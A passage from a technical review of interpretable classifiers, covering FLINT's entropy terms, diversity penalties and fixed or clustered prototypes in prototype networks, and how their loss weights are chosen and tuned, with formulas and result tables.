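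The same CIFAR-10 runs give separate evidence that the conciseness terms shorten explanations. When the conciseness and diversity terms were present only in the last epoch, the average explanation contained 4.5 attributes. The agreement term also started late in that run, so the difference may not be due to the conciseness terms alone.

FLINT's explanations were also much shorter than those of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining network on all four datasets, even though that network's L1 penalty was 2.56 times as strong. FLINT's explanations were still shorter without the entropy terms, so much of the gap must come from other differences between the two designs.

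### When low entropy produces class-exclusive attributes

The shortest possible explanation has one attribute, and the easiest way to make explanations that short is to give each class its own attribute. These attributes keep the entropy of each input low and satisfy the agreement term, but they only repeat the class scores.

Parekh and colleagues include the batch term partly to prevent this solution, but it seems to do little here. In the example with 24 attributes, going from one attribute per class to two, each for half of the class's images, raises FLINT's batch entropy only from 3.13 to 3.17. If the entropy were computed from averaged probabilities, it would rise from 2.46 to 3.03.

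The reconstruction term opposes the solution more directly, because a decoder that receives only the class cannot reconstruct the individual image. This fits the observations of Parekh and colleagues, who recognised the failure by very low entropy together with high reconstruction loss. They responded by using an earlier layer of the predictor, weakening the agreement term or strengthening the reconstruction term. They also kept the entropy terms weak for their deeper network, whose hidden layers could easily produce class-exclusive attributes.

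A good conciseness score can therefore be a sign of a problem. On QuickDraw, FLINT's explanations contained about 1.9 attributes when it read from the ninth or thirteenth convolutional layer, and 1.6 when it read from the sixteenth, which also had the worst reconstruction. Parekh and colleagues see the shorter explanations as a sign of more abstract attributes, but the attributes could equally be starting to copy the classes.

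On handwritten digits, only 14 class-attribute pairs had an average relevance above 0.2, or 1.4 per digit. The digit 1 had two attributes, one for vertical strokes and one for slanted ones, and class-exclusive attributes cannot express this kind of distinction within a class. CIFAR-10 had 32 pairs above this threshold for its ten classes, and some attributes were relevant to several classes, such as one for wheels that applied to both cars and trucks.

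Some designs have the opposite goal. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduces the mutual information between inputs and concepts while preserving the information that concepts carry about the class label. Its networks learn concepts that people have named and labelled, and the objective is meant to keep other image details from leaking into them. FLINT has no concept labels, so if it used this objective, a class-exclusive attribute would be close to ideal, since it contains all the information about the class and nothing else.

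### Newer penalties on concept activations and weights

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which adds concept layers to text classifiers, avoids the scaling problem by replacing softmax with simple division. It divides each absolute activation by their sum and takes the entropy of the result:

$$p_j=\frac{|c_j|}{\sum_m|c_m|+\varepsilon},\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\log(p_j+\varepsilon)$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The table compares this with FLINT's softmax entropy.

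| Activations | L1 norm | Softmax entropy | Entropy after division by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | 8 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.53 | 0 |
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.05 | 0 |

Dividing the activations by their sum makes the entropy depend only on how they are distributed, so scaling them all up does not lower it. A separate L1 term controls their size. *Gated Concept Adapters* does not assume that every task needs equally sparse concepts. This approach seems better than softmax entropy for a new attribute dictionary, but showing that it also gives shorter explanations would require a direct comparison on the same data.

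Other recent penalties shorten a rule that applies to all inputs. In *A Neuro-Symbolic System for Interpretable Multimodal Physiological Signals Integration*, Jamalifard, Lei and colleagues (2026) detect fatigue from eye movements and brain signals through four learned concepts. One of their three rules takes a weighted average of the concepts, and a penalty favours weights with low entropy. The weights are the same for every recording, so the penalty can simplify the rule but cannot choose different concepts for different people.

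The penalty is probably too weak to have much effect. Its loss weight is 0.001 and the entropy of four weights is at most 1.39, so it can change the loss by no more than about 0.0014, whereas a single 50% prediction adds 0.69. Jamalifard and colleagues did not test the system without the penalty, but they found that accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.4% when they removed the concept for eye movements. A stronger penalty favouring fewer concepts might therefore not have reduced accuracy.

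Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, describe each class by one prototype, a list of the concepts that should be present. The entries $p_{jk}$ lie between 0 and 1 during training, and two penalties act on them:

$$\lambda_s\sum_{j}\|p_j\|_1+\lambda_b\sum_{j,k}p_{jk}(1-p_{jk})$$

The L1 part keeps the list short. The other part is zero for entries of exactly 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes each entry towards 0 or 1. After training, Zhang and colleagues round every entry to one of these values, and the penalty makes this rounding less disruptive.

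The network predicts the class whose list has the smallest total difference from the image's concept scores. In one of the paper's examples, the list contains four of eight concepts and the total difference is 1.4. The largest part, 0.5, comes from a concept that should be absent. A short list therefore does not guarantee a short explanation, because every concept missing from the list can still add to the difference.

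## Diversity penalties and the architectures that replace them

A list of five prototypes explains little if all five show the same wing. Penalties on weights or entropy limit how many prototypes matter for a prediction, but they do not stop those prototypes from being similar. To get more varied prototypes, designers either add a loss term that penalizes similarity or change the network so that its prototypes tend to differ without such a term.

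### Why copies lower the classification loss

All prototypes of a class learn from the same cross-entropy loss, so training pushes each of them toward the feature that best separates the class from others. In an invented example, a class has a head prototype and a wing prototype. The head prototype adds 3 to the true class's lead over its rival in every photograph that shows the head, and the wing prototype adds 2 in every photograph that shows the wing. The wing is visible in 70% of photographs, regardless of whether the head is visible.

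| Photographs that show the head | Cross-entropy with two head prototypes | Cross-entropy with one head and one wing prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.072 | 0.047 |
| 98% | 0.016 | 0.025 |

The wing prototype is worth having if the head is hidden in one photograph out of ten, but a second copy of the head prototype lowers the loss more when the head is almost always visible.

Copies can arise even in the first case. Early in training, the lead is near zero in every photograph, so each prototype moves towards the part that would raise the average lead most. Matching the head would raise it by 2.7 and matching the wing by 1.4, so both prototypes move towards the head. One of them could then lower the loss by moving to the wing, but gradient descent can leave it stuck because the latent vectors in between may match neither part.

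### Penalties on distance

A hinge penalises two prototypes only while they are closer than a margin $\delta$:

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-\|p_j-p_k\|_2\big)$$

*ProtoPointNet* applies this penalty to the four prototypes of each class, with a margin of 0.3 and a loss weight of 0.01. Its prototypes have length one, so a distance of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees. Two prototypes 20 degrees apart incur no penalty, although their cosine similarity is 0.94.

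A smoother version comes from Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*. Their network, ProtoryNet, classifies reviews by matching each sentence to the nearest of 200 prototype sentences. The penalty depends only on the closest pair of prototypes, at distance $d_{\min}$:

$$\mathcal L_{div}=\sigma\big(\eta(\delta-d_{\min})\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

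With their settings, $\eta=1$ and $\delta=1$, the penalty is 0.73 for exact copies, 0.5 at the margin and 0.12 at a distance of 3. Unlike a hinge, it doesn't fall to zero at the margin. Its slope is steepest there, at 0.25, compared with 0.20 for near copies. Each step separates only one of the 19,900 pairs, so breaking up a large group of copies would take many steps.

*ProtoMask* adds up all squared distances within a class before it applies the penalty:

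$$\mathcal L_{div}=\exp\Big(-\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}\|p_i-p_j\|_2^2\Big)$$

A few large distances in the sum can make up for a distance of zero. Suppose three prototypes have to lie between 0 and 2 on a line. If they sit at 0, 1 and 2, the sum is 12, counting each pair twice. If two coincide at 0 and the third is at 2, the sum is 16. With $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty is 0.30 for the three different prototypes and only 0.20 for the arrangement with a duplicate. A hinge on each pair avoids this problem.

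### Orthogonality and plain cosine penalties

Other designs penalise the angle between prototypes. For prototypes of length one, with $\theta_{jk}$ the angle between two of them, the usual orthogonality penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{orth}=\sum_{j\neq k}\cos^2\theta_{jk}=\|PP^{\top}-I\|_F^2$$

where the rows of $P$ are the prototypes. It is zero only if all of them are at right angles. ProtoVAE's term is a version of it. TesNet, which gives each class its own subspace of the latent space, also penalises departures from orthogonality, as do Deformable ProtoPNet and the EEG network of Tang and colleagues.

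Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, use the plain cosine instead. Their network, BotCL, has a dictionary of $k$ learned concepts, each with an attention map that marks where the concept occurs in an image. For each concept they average the image features under that map over the images in a batch that contain the concept, which gives a vector $\bar v_\kappa$. The penalty is the mean cosine similarity between these vectors:

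$$\mathcal L_{dis}=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{\kappa\neq\kappa'}\cos(\bar v_\kappa,\bar v_{\kappa'})$$

This term's advantage is that it compares what the concepts pick out in images, not just their stored vectors. However, negative cosines can offset positive ones. Four vectors that point north, east, south and west have a mean pairwise cosine of −1/3, but so do two identical vectors pointing north and two pointing south. Squaring the cosines removes this tie, because the mean becomes 1/3 for the four different directions and 1 for the two pairs of copies.

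The penalties also differ in when they act. The table shows how strongly each penalty pushes two unit-length prototypes apart, measured as a slope per radian. A negative value means the penalty pulls them together.

| Angle between prototypes | Hinge on distance, margin 0.3 | Squared cosine | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 15° | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 45° | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
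| 85° | 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 |

The hinge acts at nearly full strength on close copies and stops at its margin, after which only the other loss terms decide where the prototypes go. The squared cosine keeps pushing until the prototypes are at right angles, but its gradient is small for near copies and zero for exact ones. It should therefore be better at keeping prototypes apart from the start than at separating them after a collapse. It also pushes apart prototypes that ought to be fairly similar, such as those for a folded and a spread wing.

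Wang and colleagues varied the weight of their penalty. Accuracy hardly changed on bird photographs or on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, apart from a slight drop on the birds when the weight was zero. Large weights made training fail.

### How many prototypes can be orthogonal

A latent space with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ vectors at right angles. If there are $m>d$ prototypes, the penalty has a minimum above zero, which follows from the matrix $G=PP^{\top}$ of all pairwise cosines:

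1. The diagonal of $G$ contains $m$ ones, so its eigenvalues sum to $m$.
2. $G$ has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, and none is negative.
3. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $d$ are equal to $m/d$, which gives $d\,(m/d)^2=m^2/d$.
4. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared cosines, including the $m$ ones on the diagonal.

For distinct prototypes, the mean squared cosine is therefore at least

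$$\frac{m^2/d-m}{m(m-1)}=\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}$$

For example, three vectors in a plane have a minimum of 0.25, which they reach when their lines cross at 60 degrees. For ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes in 128 dimensions, the minimum is 0.0073, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 85 degrees, so the limit is not severe. Random directions average 1/128, or 0.0078, which is nearly as low.

The larger problem with penalising all 2,000 prototypes at once is that copies barely increase the penalty. The squared cosines between distinct prototypes sum to at least 29,250, counting each pair twice, and a pair of exact copies contributes only 2. Within a class of ten prototypes, the minimum is zero, so the same pair can account for the whole penalty. This is a good reason to apply the penalty to each class separately.

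*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that vectors without negative entries can be orthogonal only if no two of them share a nonzero coordinate. The sigmoid in ProtoPNet's encoder makes every coordinate positive, so ten nearly orthogonal prototypes would have to divide up the 128 coordinates, about 13 each. No prototype could then represent a feature that the encoder spreads over many coordinates.

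A threshold is more suitable for such a space. Mohammed, Tavanapong and colleagues (2025), in *CountXplain*, count cells in microscope images with prototypes for cells and for background. Their features also pass through a sigmoid, and they penalise similarity only above 0.8:

$$\max(0,\ p_i^{\top}p_j-0.8)$$

Two vectors with random coordinates between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so a much lower threshold would penalise unrelated prototypes. Mohammed and colleagues call $p_i^{\top}p_j$ a cosine similarity, which is true only for vectors of length one. If the prototypes are not normalised, training could lower the penalty by shrinking them.

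### Keeping every prototype in use

Prototypes can satisfy a penalty on their similarity to each other without matching any data. In one ProtoryNet trained on Amazon reviews, 92 of the 200 prototypes were not the closest to any sentence in the validation set, while a single prototype was the closest to more than 40% of the sentences. Hong and colleagues suspect that the diversity term is responsible, because once a few prototypes cover the data, it pushes the superfluous ones away from those prototypes and therefore away from the sentences.

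This is plausible, but they did not count unused prototypes in a network without the term. Their training also includes a term like Li and colleagues' $R_2$, which moves a prototype only if it is the nearest one to some sentence. Every ten epochs, projection puts each prototype back on a training sentence, so the unused ones cannot all have drifted far from the data.

Hong and colleagues remove rarely used prototypes after training and retrain the layers that follow. With 14 of the 200 prototypes left, accuracy on the Amazon reviews was still 91.8%. For this task, starting with too many prototypes and pruning them was evidently easier than making use of all of them.

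*ProtoPointNet* instead relies on its coverage term, which is Li and colleagues' $R_1$ restricted to one class. The coverage term serves the same purpose as FLINT's batch-entropy term. It pulls an isolated prototype back to the data even if other prototypes are closer to every example.

Coverage does not imply diversity, since four identical prototypes on one training example have a coverage penalty of zero. The coverage term therefore needs a hinge term for diversity, but the two can conflict when a class has fewer distinct patterns than prototypes. *ProtoPointNet* does not test the network without either term, so their effect on its dental scan results is unknown.

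### Different vectors, same image region

Even orthogonal prototypes can match the same patch. With prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a patch vector of (0.71, 0.71) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both. If that patch is the best match for both prototypes, the explanation shows it twice. Neighbouring patches cause a similar problem. The encoder computes their vectors from overlapping areas of the image, so the vectors can differ while representing much the same content.

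Zhu, Fan and colleagues measure this overlap directly in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025). On each test image, they draw a box around the spot where each prototype of the true class matches best. The sides of each box are a quarter as long as the image's. Their distinctiveness score is 1 minus the average overlap between pairs of boxes, where overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area. They train several networks on the bird photographs with five prototypes per class and the same encoder, DINOv2, which learned its features from unlabeled images.

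| Network | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 10.3% | 88.1% |
| EvalProtoPNet | 72.1% | 90.1% |
| TesNet | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| ProtoPool | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 94.5% | 90.8% |

ProtoPNet's five boxes overlap by 88% on average, so its explanations show almost the same place five times. Zhu and colleagues suggest that orthogonality penalties may explain the better scores of TesNet and EvalProtoPNet, which builds on TesNet. But the penalty is not enough by itself, since Deformable ProtoPNet also has one and scores no better than ProtoPNet, and TesNet's score falls to 41.2% with three prototypes per class.

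Concepts that cover different regions can also fail to differ in meaning. BotCL shows this on artificial images whose class is determined by five shapes, so the correct concepts are known. With 15 concepts, its accuracy was 99.8%, but a single concept often covered more than one shape. Wang and colleagues report a purity of 0.74, where 1 means that each concept covers a single shape. K-means clustering of the features reached a purity of 0.98, but its accuracy was only 74.7%.

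### OPAL's fixed prototypes

OPAL has no diversity penalty and trains on cross-entropy alone. Its prototypes are the axes of the coordinate system, so they are orthogonal from the start and never move. For the 200 bird species, with five prototypes each, it works as follows:

1. A learned linear layer turns the encoder's 7 × 7 grid of vectors into 1,000 maps, one for each prototype.
2. At every grid cell, a softmax across the 1,000 maps makes their values sum to 1.
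3. The network takes the largest value in each map and records its location. It scales the resulting vector of 1,000 numbers to length one and calls it $z$.
4. The score of class $c$ is $-\|z-a_c\|_2$. The anchor $a_c$ has the value $1/\sqrt5$ in the five coordinates of class $c$ and 0 everywhere else.

The anchor rewards the use of all five prototypes. If $z$ is spread evenly over the five coordinates of its class, its distance to the anchor is 0. If $z$ is concentrated on one of them, the distance is 1.05, not much less than the 1.41 between $z$ and the anchors of other classes.

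This pressure toward an even spread also lasts through training. The scores of two classes in OPAL can differ by at most 1.41, so with 200 classes the true class gets a probability of at most 2%, and the cross-entropy cannot fall below 3.9. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, the gradient from an image fades once the network classifies it confidently. The 2% limit also makes OPAL's probabilities useless as a measure of confidence.

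The softmax in step 2 then makes the maps compete for locations. If two maps are equally strong at a cell, neither can exceed 0.5 there. Raising one lowers the other, whose maximum then tends to move to another cell. Training therefore tends to place prototypes at different locations but doesn't guarantee it. The formula allows several prototypes to share a location, although Carretero and colleagues conclude that they cannot. If all five maps of a class have the value 0.2 at every cell, scaling turns the result into exactly $a_c$, the best possible score.

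The tendency is strong in practice. Carretero and colleagues define spatial collapse for an image from the number $u$ of different grid cells at which the $m$ prototypes of its class peak:

$$\mathrm{SPC}=1-\frac{u-1}{m-1}$$

Five prototypes that peak at four different cells score 25%, and five that peak at the same cell score 100%. The table compares OPAL with a version without the softmax and with an ordinary classifier that uses the same encoder, ConvNeXt-Tiny.

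| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, OPAL | Accuracy without softmax | Collapse, OPAL | Collapse without softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.2% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 1.7% | 77.3% |
| Cars | 87.8% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 1.4% | 78.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 91.0% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 1.0% | 93.2% |
| Dogs | 85.3% | 86.9% | 87.2% | 4.9% | 93.6% |
| Flowers | 95.6% | 96.1% | 94.0% | 0.1% | 72.1% |

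The prototypes are exactly orthogonal in both versions, so the last column is the clearest evidence that orthogonality does not make prototypes correspond to different image regions. On the two pet datasets, the version with severe collapse was slightly more accurate, so validation accuracy would not have revealed the collapse.

OPAL was more accurate than eight other interpretable networks on every dataset except cars, where TesNet reached 92.6% and LucidPPN reached 91.6%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, OPAL's accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary classifier.

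In further tests, the fixed anchors raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points over matching versions without them. Replacing the maximum in step 3 with an average and removing the softmax left accuracy on birds almost unchanged at 85.0%, but lowered the consistency score from 50.5 to 40.3. This score measures whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different photographs. ProtoPNet scored 28.3.

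The number of prototypes still matters. Accuracy on birds was 81.3% with one prototype per class, 85.6% with five and 84.5% with ten. With ten, some prototypes settled on uninformative areas or background. Forcing prototypes to different places helps only if the object has enough distinctive parts.

OPAL also gives up ProtoPNet's comparison of a new photograph with particular training images, because its prototypes are axes rather than patches from those images. A user therefore has to infer what a prototype means from the images that activate it most, as with FLINT's attributes.

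### One attention head per prototype

Lin and Wright's network, DAPL, keeps ProtoPNet's learned prototypes but compares each one with different features. It passes the encoder's grid through ten attention heads, which are separate learned ways of combining information from different parts of the image. Each class has ten prototypes, one per head, and the network compares each prototype only with its own head's output.

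Attention heads often specialise, but nothing in this layout prevents two of them from representing the same wing. Lin and Wright acknowledge that prototypes in different heads may still converge on one highly discriminative feature. They therefore add a contrastive loss to ProtoPNet's usual terms. For head $h$, a prototype $i$ that belongs to it and a prototype $k$ that does not, the loss is

$$\max(0,\ \mu-s_{h,i}+s_{h,k})$$

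where $s$ is the similarity score and $\mu$ a margin. If the margin is 1 and a head's own prototype scores 3.0, another prototype with a score of 2.5 adds 0.5 to the loss, and one with a score of 1.8 adds nothing.

Another loss penalises prototypes whose activation falls mostly on the background. It needs masks that separate the bird from the background, which the bird dataset supplies but most datasets do not. The same masks restrict projection to patches that lie mostly on the bird.

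Lin and Wright evaluate the result with two measures based on labelled body parts. They assign a prototype to a part if its activation covers more than a fifth of that part. Coverage is the harmonic mean of two shares: the prototypes that match at least one part, and the parts that at least one prototype matches. Diversity is

$$1-\frac{\text{redundancy}+\text{imbalance}}{2}$$

Redundancy is the average overlap between prototypes assigned to the same part. Imbalance is how unequally the prototypes are distributed across parts, measured by the Gini coefficient. For example, a redundancy of 0.4 and an imbalance of 0.6 give a diversity of 0.5.

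| Network | Diversity | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40% |
| DAPL without the background loss | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.57% |
| DAPL | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69% |
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.68% |

PixPNet, a variant designed to tie prototypes more exactly to pixels, has the highest diversity but by far the lowest coverage, so neither score is enough on its own.

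DAPL improves on ProtoPNet in all three columns, but the architecture accounts for only part of this. Of the 0.275 gain in diversity, 0.150 came with the background training. The remaining 0.125 combines the effects of the attention heads and the contrastive loss, because Lin and Wright did not train a model without that loss. When they varied the loss's weight, coverage was 0.523 at a weight of 0.01, reached its best value of 0.600 at 0.5, and ranged from 0.434 to 0.579 at weights of 1 or more. These runs suggest that the heads alone are not enough, although Lin and Wright report only coverage and accuracy for the runs, not diversity.

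DAPL's gain in diversity over ProtoPNet is doubtful on a dataset of manipulated face videos. ProtoPNet scored 0.312. Lin and Wright report a score for DAPL with the background loss of 0.318 in their results table but 0.442 in the text. Without that loss, DAPL scored between 0.294 and 0.378, depending on the size of the heads. Coverage rose clearly, from 0.288 for ProtoPNet to at least 0.478 for every version of DAPL.

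### Clustering instead of gradient descent

Another way to prevent collapse is to stop cross-entropy from moving the prototypes. Zhu and colleagues instead compute the prototypes by clustering patch features from a frozen DINOv2. For each class, they take all the patches in a batch that show the object in that class's images, and assign each patch to one of the class's prototypes. The assignment maximises total similarity while giving every prototype about the same number of patches. Each prototype then moves a small step towards the average of its patches.

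The equal shares prevent collapse because two nearly identical prototypes cannot keep the same patches, so they receive different ones and move apart. Without the constraints on the assignment, distinctiveness was 49.5% and the network classified only 9.3% of the birds correctly.

However, parts of a bird do not take up equal areas. Suppose that of 100 patches, 60 show the wing and back, 25 show the head and 15 show the legs. If five prototypes are assigned 20 patches each, three will cover the wing and back, one will cover the head, and the last will cover a mixture of legs and head. *PIP-Net*'s objection to equal use of prototypes applies here too.

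In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the prototypes and train an added block of the encoder. Besides cross-entropy, the loss has a term that keeps each patch $f$ close to its assigned prototype $p_i$ and away from the other prototypes of the class:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(f^{\top}p_i)}{\sum_{k}\exp(f^{\top}p_k)}$$

(The printed formula lacks the minus sign and the logarithm, and minimising it as it stands would push patches away from their prototypes.)

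| Training | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering only | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| Clustering, then cross-entropy | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Clustering, then cross-entropy and the patch term | 96.7% | 91.0% |

The middle row shows the effect of cross-entropy on the encoder alone. The prototypes are frozen, so they cannot become copies of each other, but after training they match more of the same image regions because the encoder moves the patches. A penalty on the distance between prototypes could not have detected this overlap, and the term that fixed it acts on the patches.

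KMEx, by Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, leaves the encoder unchanged as well. It converts an ordinary trained classifier into a prototype network in two steps:

1. For each class, encode the training images and run k-means on the resulting vectors. This algorithm alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors. The final centres are the prototypes.
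2. Replace the classifier's last layer with a rule that predicts the class of the nearest prototype.

Running k-means within each class lowers Li and colleagues' $R_2$. This discourages duplicate centres, because placing a duplicate elsewhere could lower $R_2$ further. The method has no loss weight to tune, and Gautam and colleagues found that the converted networks matched the accuracy of the originals.

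KMEx can only find variety that the encoder has preserved. If the trained encoder maps all woodpecker images to nearly the same point, k-means returns several prototypes around that point. Each prototype also stands for a whole image, so it cannot represent a part such as a wing or a head separately. The converted network is a new classifier, and its explanations do not account for the predictions of the original last layer.

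Gautam and colleagues also used KMEx as a baseline for ProtoPNet, FLINT and ProtoVAE. They found that most existing prototype networks have prototypes that never contribute to a prediction, and that losses meant to increase diversity do not necessarily make prototypes capture different attributes of the data.

### Choosing between penalties and architectures

No study compares these designs with the same encoder and measure, and the choice of measure affects the result. Suppose two prototypes peak at neighbouring grid cells on a wing, 32 pixels apart in an image 224 pixels wide. They have not collapsed at all under Carretero and colleagues' measure, but their boxes overlap by 27% under Zhu and colleagues' measure. Under Lin and Wright's measure, they belong to the same part and lower the diversity score if other parts have no prototype.

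OPAL has the best evidence for its central mechanism, because the versions with and without the softmax are otherwise identical and their results differ greatly on all five datasets. It seems the best choice for a new image classifier whose users do not need to see a specific training patch. Zhu and colleagues' network suits users who do, because it keeps projection, but it relies on an encoder whose features already group by object part. DAPL is harder to recommend until someone tests its attention heads without the added losses.

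A penalty within each class remains the easiest change to an existing ProtoPNet. A hinge is safer if some prototypes should be allowed to resemble one another, and an orthogonality term is safer if they start out well separated. Either penalty can be near zero while all the prototypes match the same wing, so the designer should check where they match in test images.

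## How the loss weights are chosen

A designer who adds a diversity penalty to a ProtoPNet also has to choose the penalty's weight in the loss. Willard and colleagues note that researchers in this field rarely document how they chose their weights.

### Why a weight means little by itself

Two weights are comparable only if they multiply terms on the same scale. On handwritten digits, Li and colleagues give the reconstruction error a weight of 0.05, and Parekh and colleagues give it a weight of 0.8 in FLINT. Li and colleagues add up the squared errors of all 784 pixels, whereas FLINT's reported loss of 0.029 is so low that it must be an average per pixel. A weight of 0.05 on the sum equals a weight of 39 on the average, so Li and colleagues weight reconstruction about 49 times as heavily as Parekh and colleagues do, although their stated weight is one-sixteenth as large.

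The scale of the pixel values matters too. FLINT's sketches have pixel values from 0 to 1, but it normalises the pixels of its CIFAR-10 photographs to a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation was 0.25 before, this multiplies every squared error by 16, so the same weight has 16 times the effect.

Some loss terms grow with the amount of data. In *P²GNN*, Jain, Arora and colleagues (2026) add prototypes to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a website. They use the prototypes to improve accuracy rather than to explain predictions. One of their terms is the negative sum of each node's cosine similarity to its closest prototype. As written, this term can fall to −183 on their smallest graph and to about −3.5 million on their largest, so no single weight suits both unless the code averages over nodes. They advise matching the scale of each term to that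 of the cross-entropy.

Loss terms with matched values can still affect training very differently, because the updates depend on the terms' gradients. FLINT's batch entropy, for example, can be close to its maximum, where its value is large but its gradient is almost zero. Gradients also change during training. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has size $1-\hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the probability the network gives that class. This size is 0.5 when $\hat y$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $\hat y$ is 0.99. The gradient of an L1 penalty keeps the same size, so with a fixed weight the penalty counts 50 times as much, relative to classification, on an image with $\hat y = 0.99$ as on one with $\hat y = 0.5$.

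Copying a weight correctly also means checking its sign. In *Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes*, Sinhamahapatra, Shit and colleagues (2024) write the separation term as a plain distance and add it to the loss, so its weight must be negative to push classes apart. Willard and colleagues list a typical cluster weight of −0.8, which makes sense if their term measures similarity instead of distance. Jain, Arora and colleagues describe a diversity term that maximises entropy, but their formula adds entropy to a loss that training minimises.

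### Published settings

The next table lists settings for four networks. ProtoVerse, by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, grades spinal fractures in CT scans. Proto-lm, by Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), adds prototypes to a pretrained language model so that it classifies a text by its similarity to training texts.

| Network | Weight of classification loss | Weights of other terms |
|---|---|---|
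| Li and colleagues, digits | 1 | Reconstruction 0.05; each of the two distance terms 0.05 |
| ProtoPNet, common defaults | 1 | Cluster 0.8; separation 0.08 |
| ProtoVerse | 1 | Diversity 0.3, alongside cluster and separation terms |
| Proto-lm, film reviews | 0.3 | Cohesion 0.35; separation 0.35 |

Proto-lm gives its separation term the same weight as its cohesion term, the counterpart of ProtoPNet's cluster term. With equal weights, ProtoPNet could soon lower its loss by stretching the latent space, but proto-lm is less prone to this problem. Its cohesion term averages the squared distances from a text to the $K$ farthest prototypes of its own class, and its separation term does the same for the $K$ nearest prototypes of other classes. Stretching the space therefore lowers the loss only once those $K$ prototypes of the text's own class are, on average, closer to it than the $K$ from other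 classes.

FLINT has four weights, and Parekh and colleagues set them separately for each dataset:

| Term | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | QuickDraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the predictor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness and diversity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| L1 norm, within the conciseness and diversity term | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

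The L1 norm's weight in the total loss is the product of the last two rows, so it is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.3 for QuickDraw. The ratio of the reconstruction weight to the agreement weight varies far more, from 1.6 on MNIST to 50 on QuickDraw, although both datasets consist of simple drawings with pixel values from 0 to 1.

### Tuning FLINT by symptoms

Parekh and colleagues arrived at these numbers by watching for signs of trouble:

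1. They tried reconstruction weights from 0.8 up to 20 and stopped at a value for which the reconstruction loss fell by at least half during training. The lowest value was enough for digits and clothing. Very high values can make the gradients explode, which ruins the training run.
2. They chose an agreement weight high enough for the interpreter and the predictor to agree on about 90% of inputs, but low enough to keep the attributes from becoming class-exclusive, a failure that shows in a high reconstruction loss.
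3. They set the other two weights mostly by judgement, and found that small changes to them made little difference.

The low agreement weight for QuickDraw comes from the second rule, because higher weights produced class-exclusive attributes. The FLINT paper halved the agreement weight on CIFAR-10 for the same reason when it applied the method to a fixed classifier.

These rules are easy to follow and target known failures, but a symptom can have more than one cause. On QuickDraw, with the weights unchanged, agreement was 19.5% with four attributes, 57.6% with eight and 90.8% with 24. Raising the agreement weight in response to the 57.6% result would not fix the shortage of attributes, and might also make the attributes class-exclusive. Parekh and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the number of attributes by cross-validation, and stopping when adding more no longer improves agreement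 much. The 90% target is not always reachable. With 200 bird species, agreement was only 80.0%, even though they had raised the agreement weight to 1.0.

The rule about halving the reconstruction loss depends on how bad the untrained decoder is. A fixed reference, such as the error of a decoder that always outputs the average image, would be more reliable. On normalised CIFAR-10 photographs that error is about 1, so FLINT's loss of 0.42 means its decoder recovers somewhat more than half of the variation between images.

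FLINT's tolerance for changes in the L1 weight is also limited. On QuickDraw, with the entropy terms on, agreement was 91.2%, 90.7% and 90.8% at L1 strengths of 1, 2 and 3, but dropped to 82.9% at a strength of 5. Without the entropy terms, it dropped from 91.2% at a strength of 3 to 84.2% at a strength of 5.

Tuning the weights by symptoms finds values that avoid failure but leaves many combinations untried. Limited computing time does not seem to be the reason for tuning this way, because training FLINT on CIFAR-10 took about 26 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

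### Adding the terms in stages

When Parekh and colleagues used all of FLINT's losses from the start, training often went badly. They therefore train with only the classification and reconstruction losses for two epochs, then add the agreement term in the third and the conciseness and diversity terms in the fourth.

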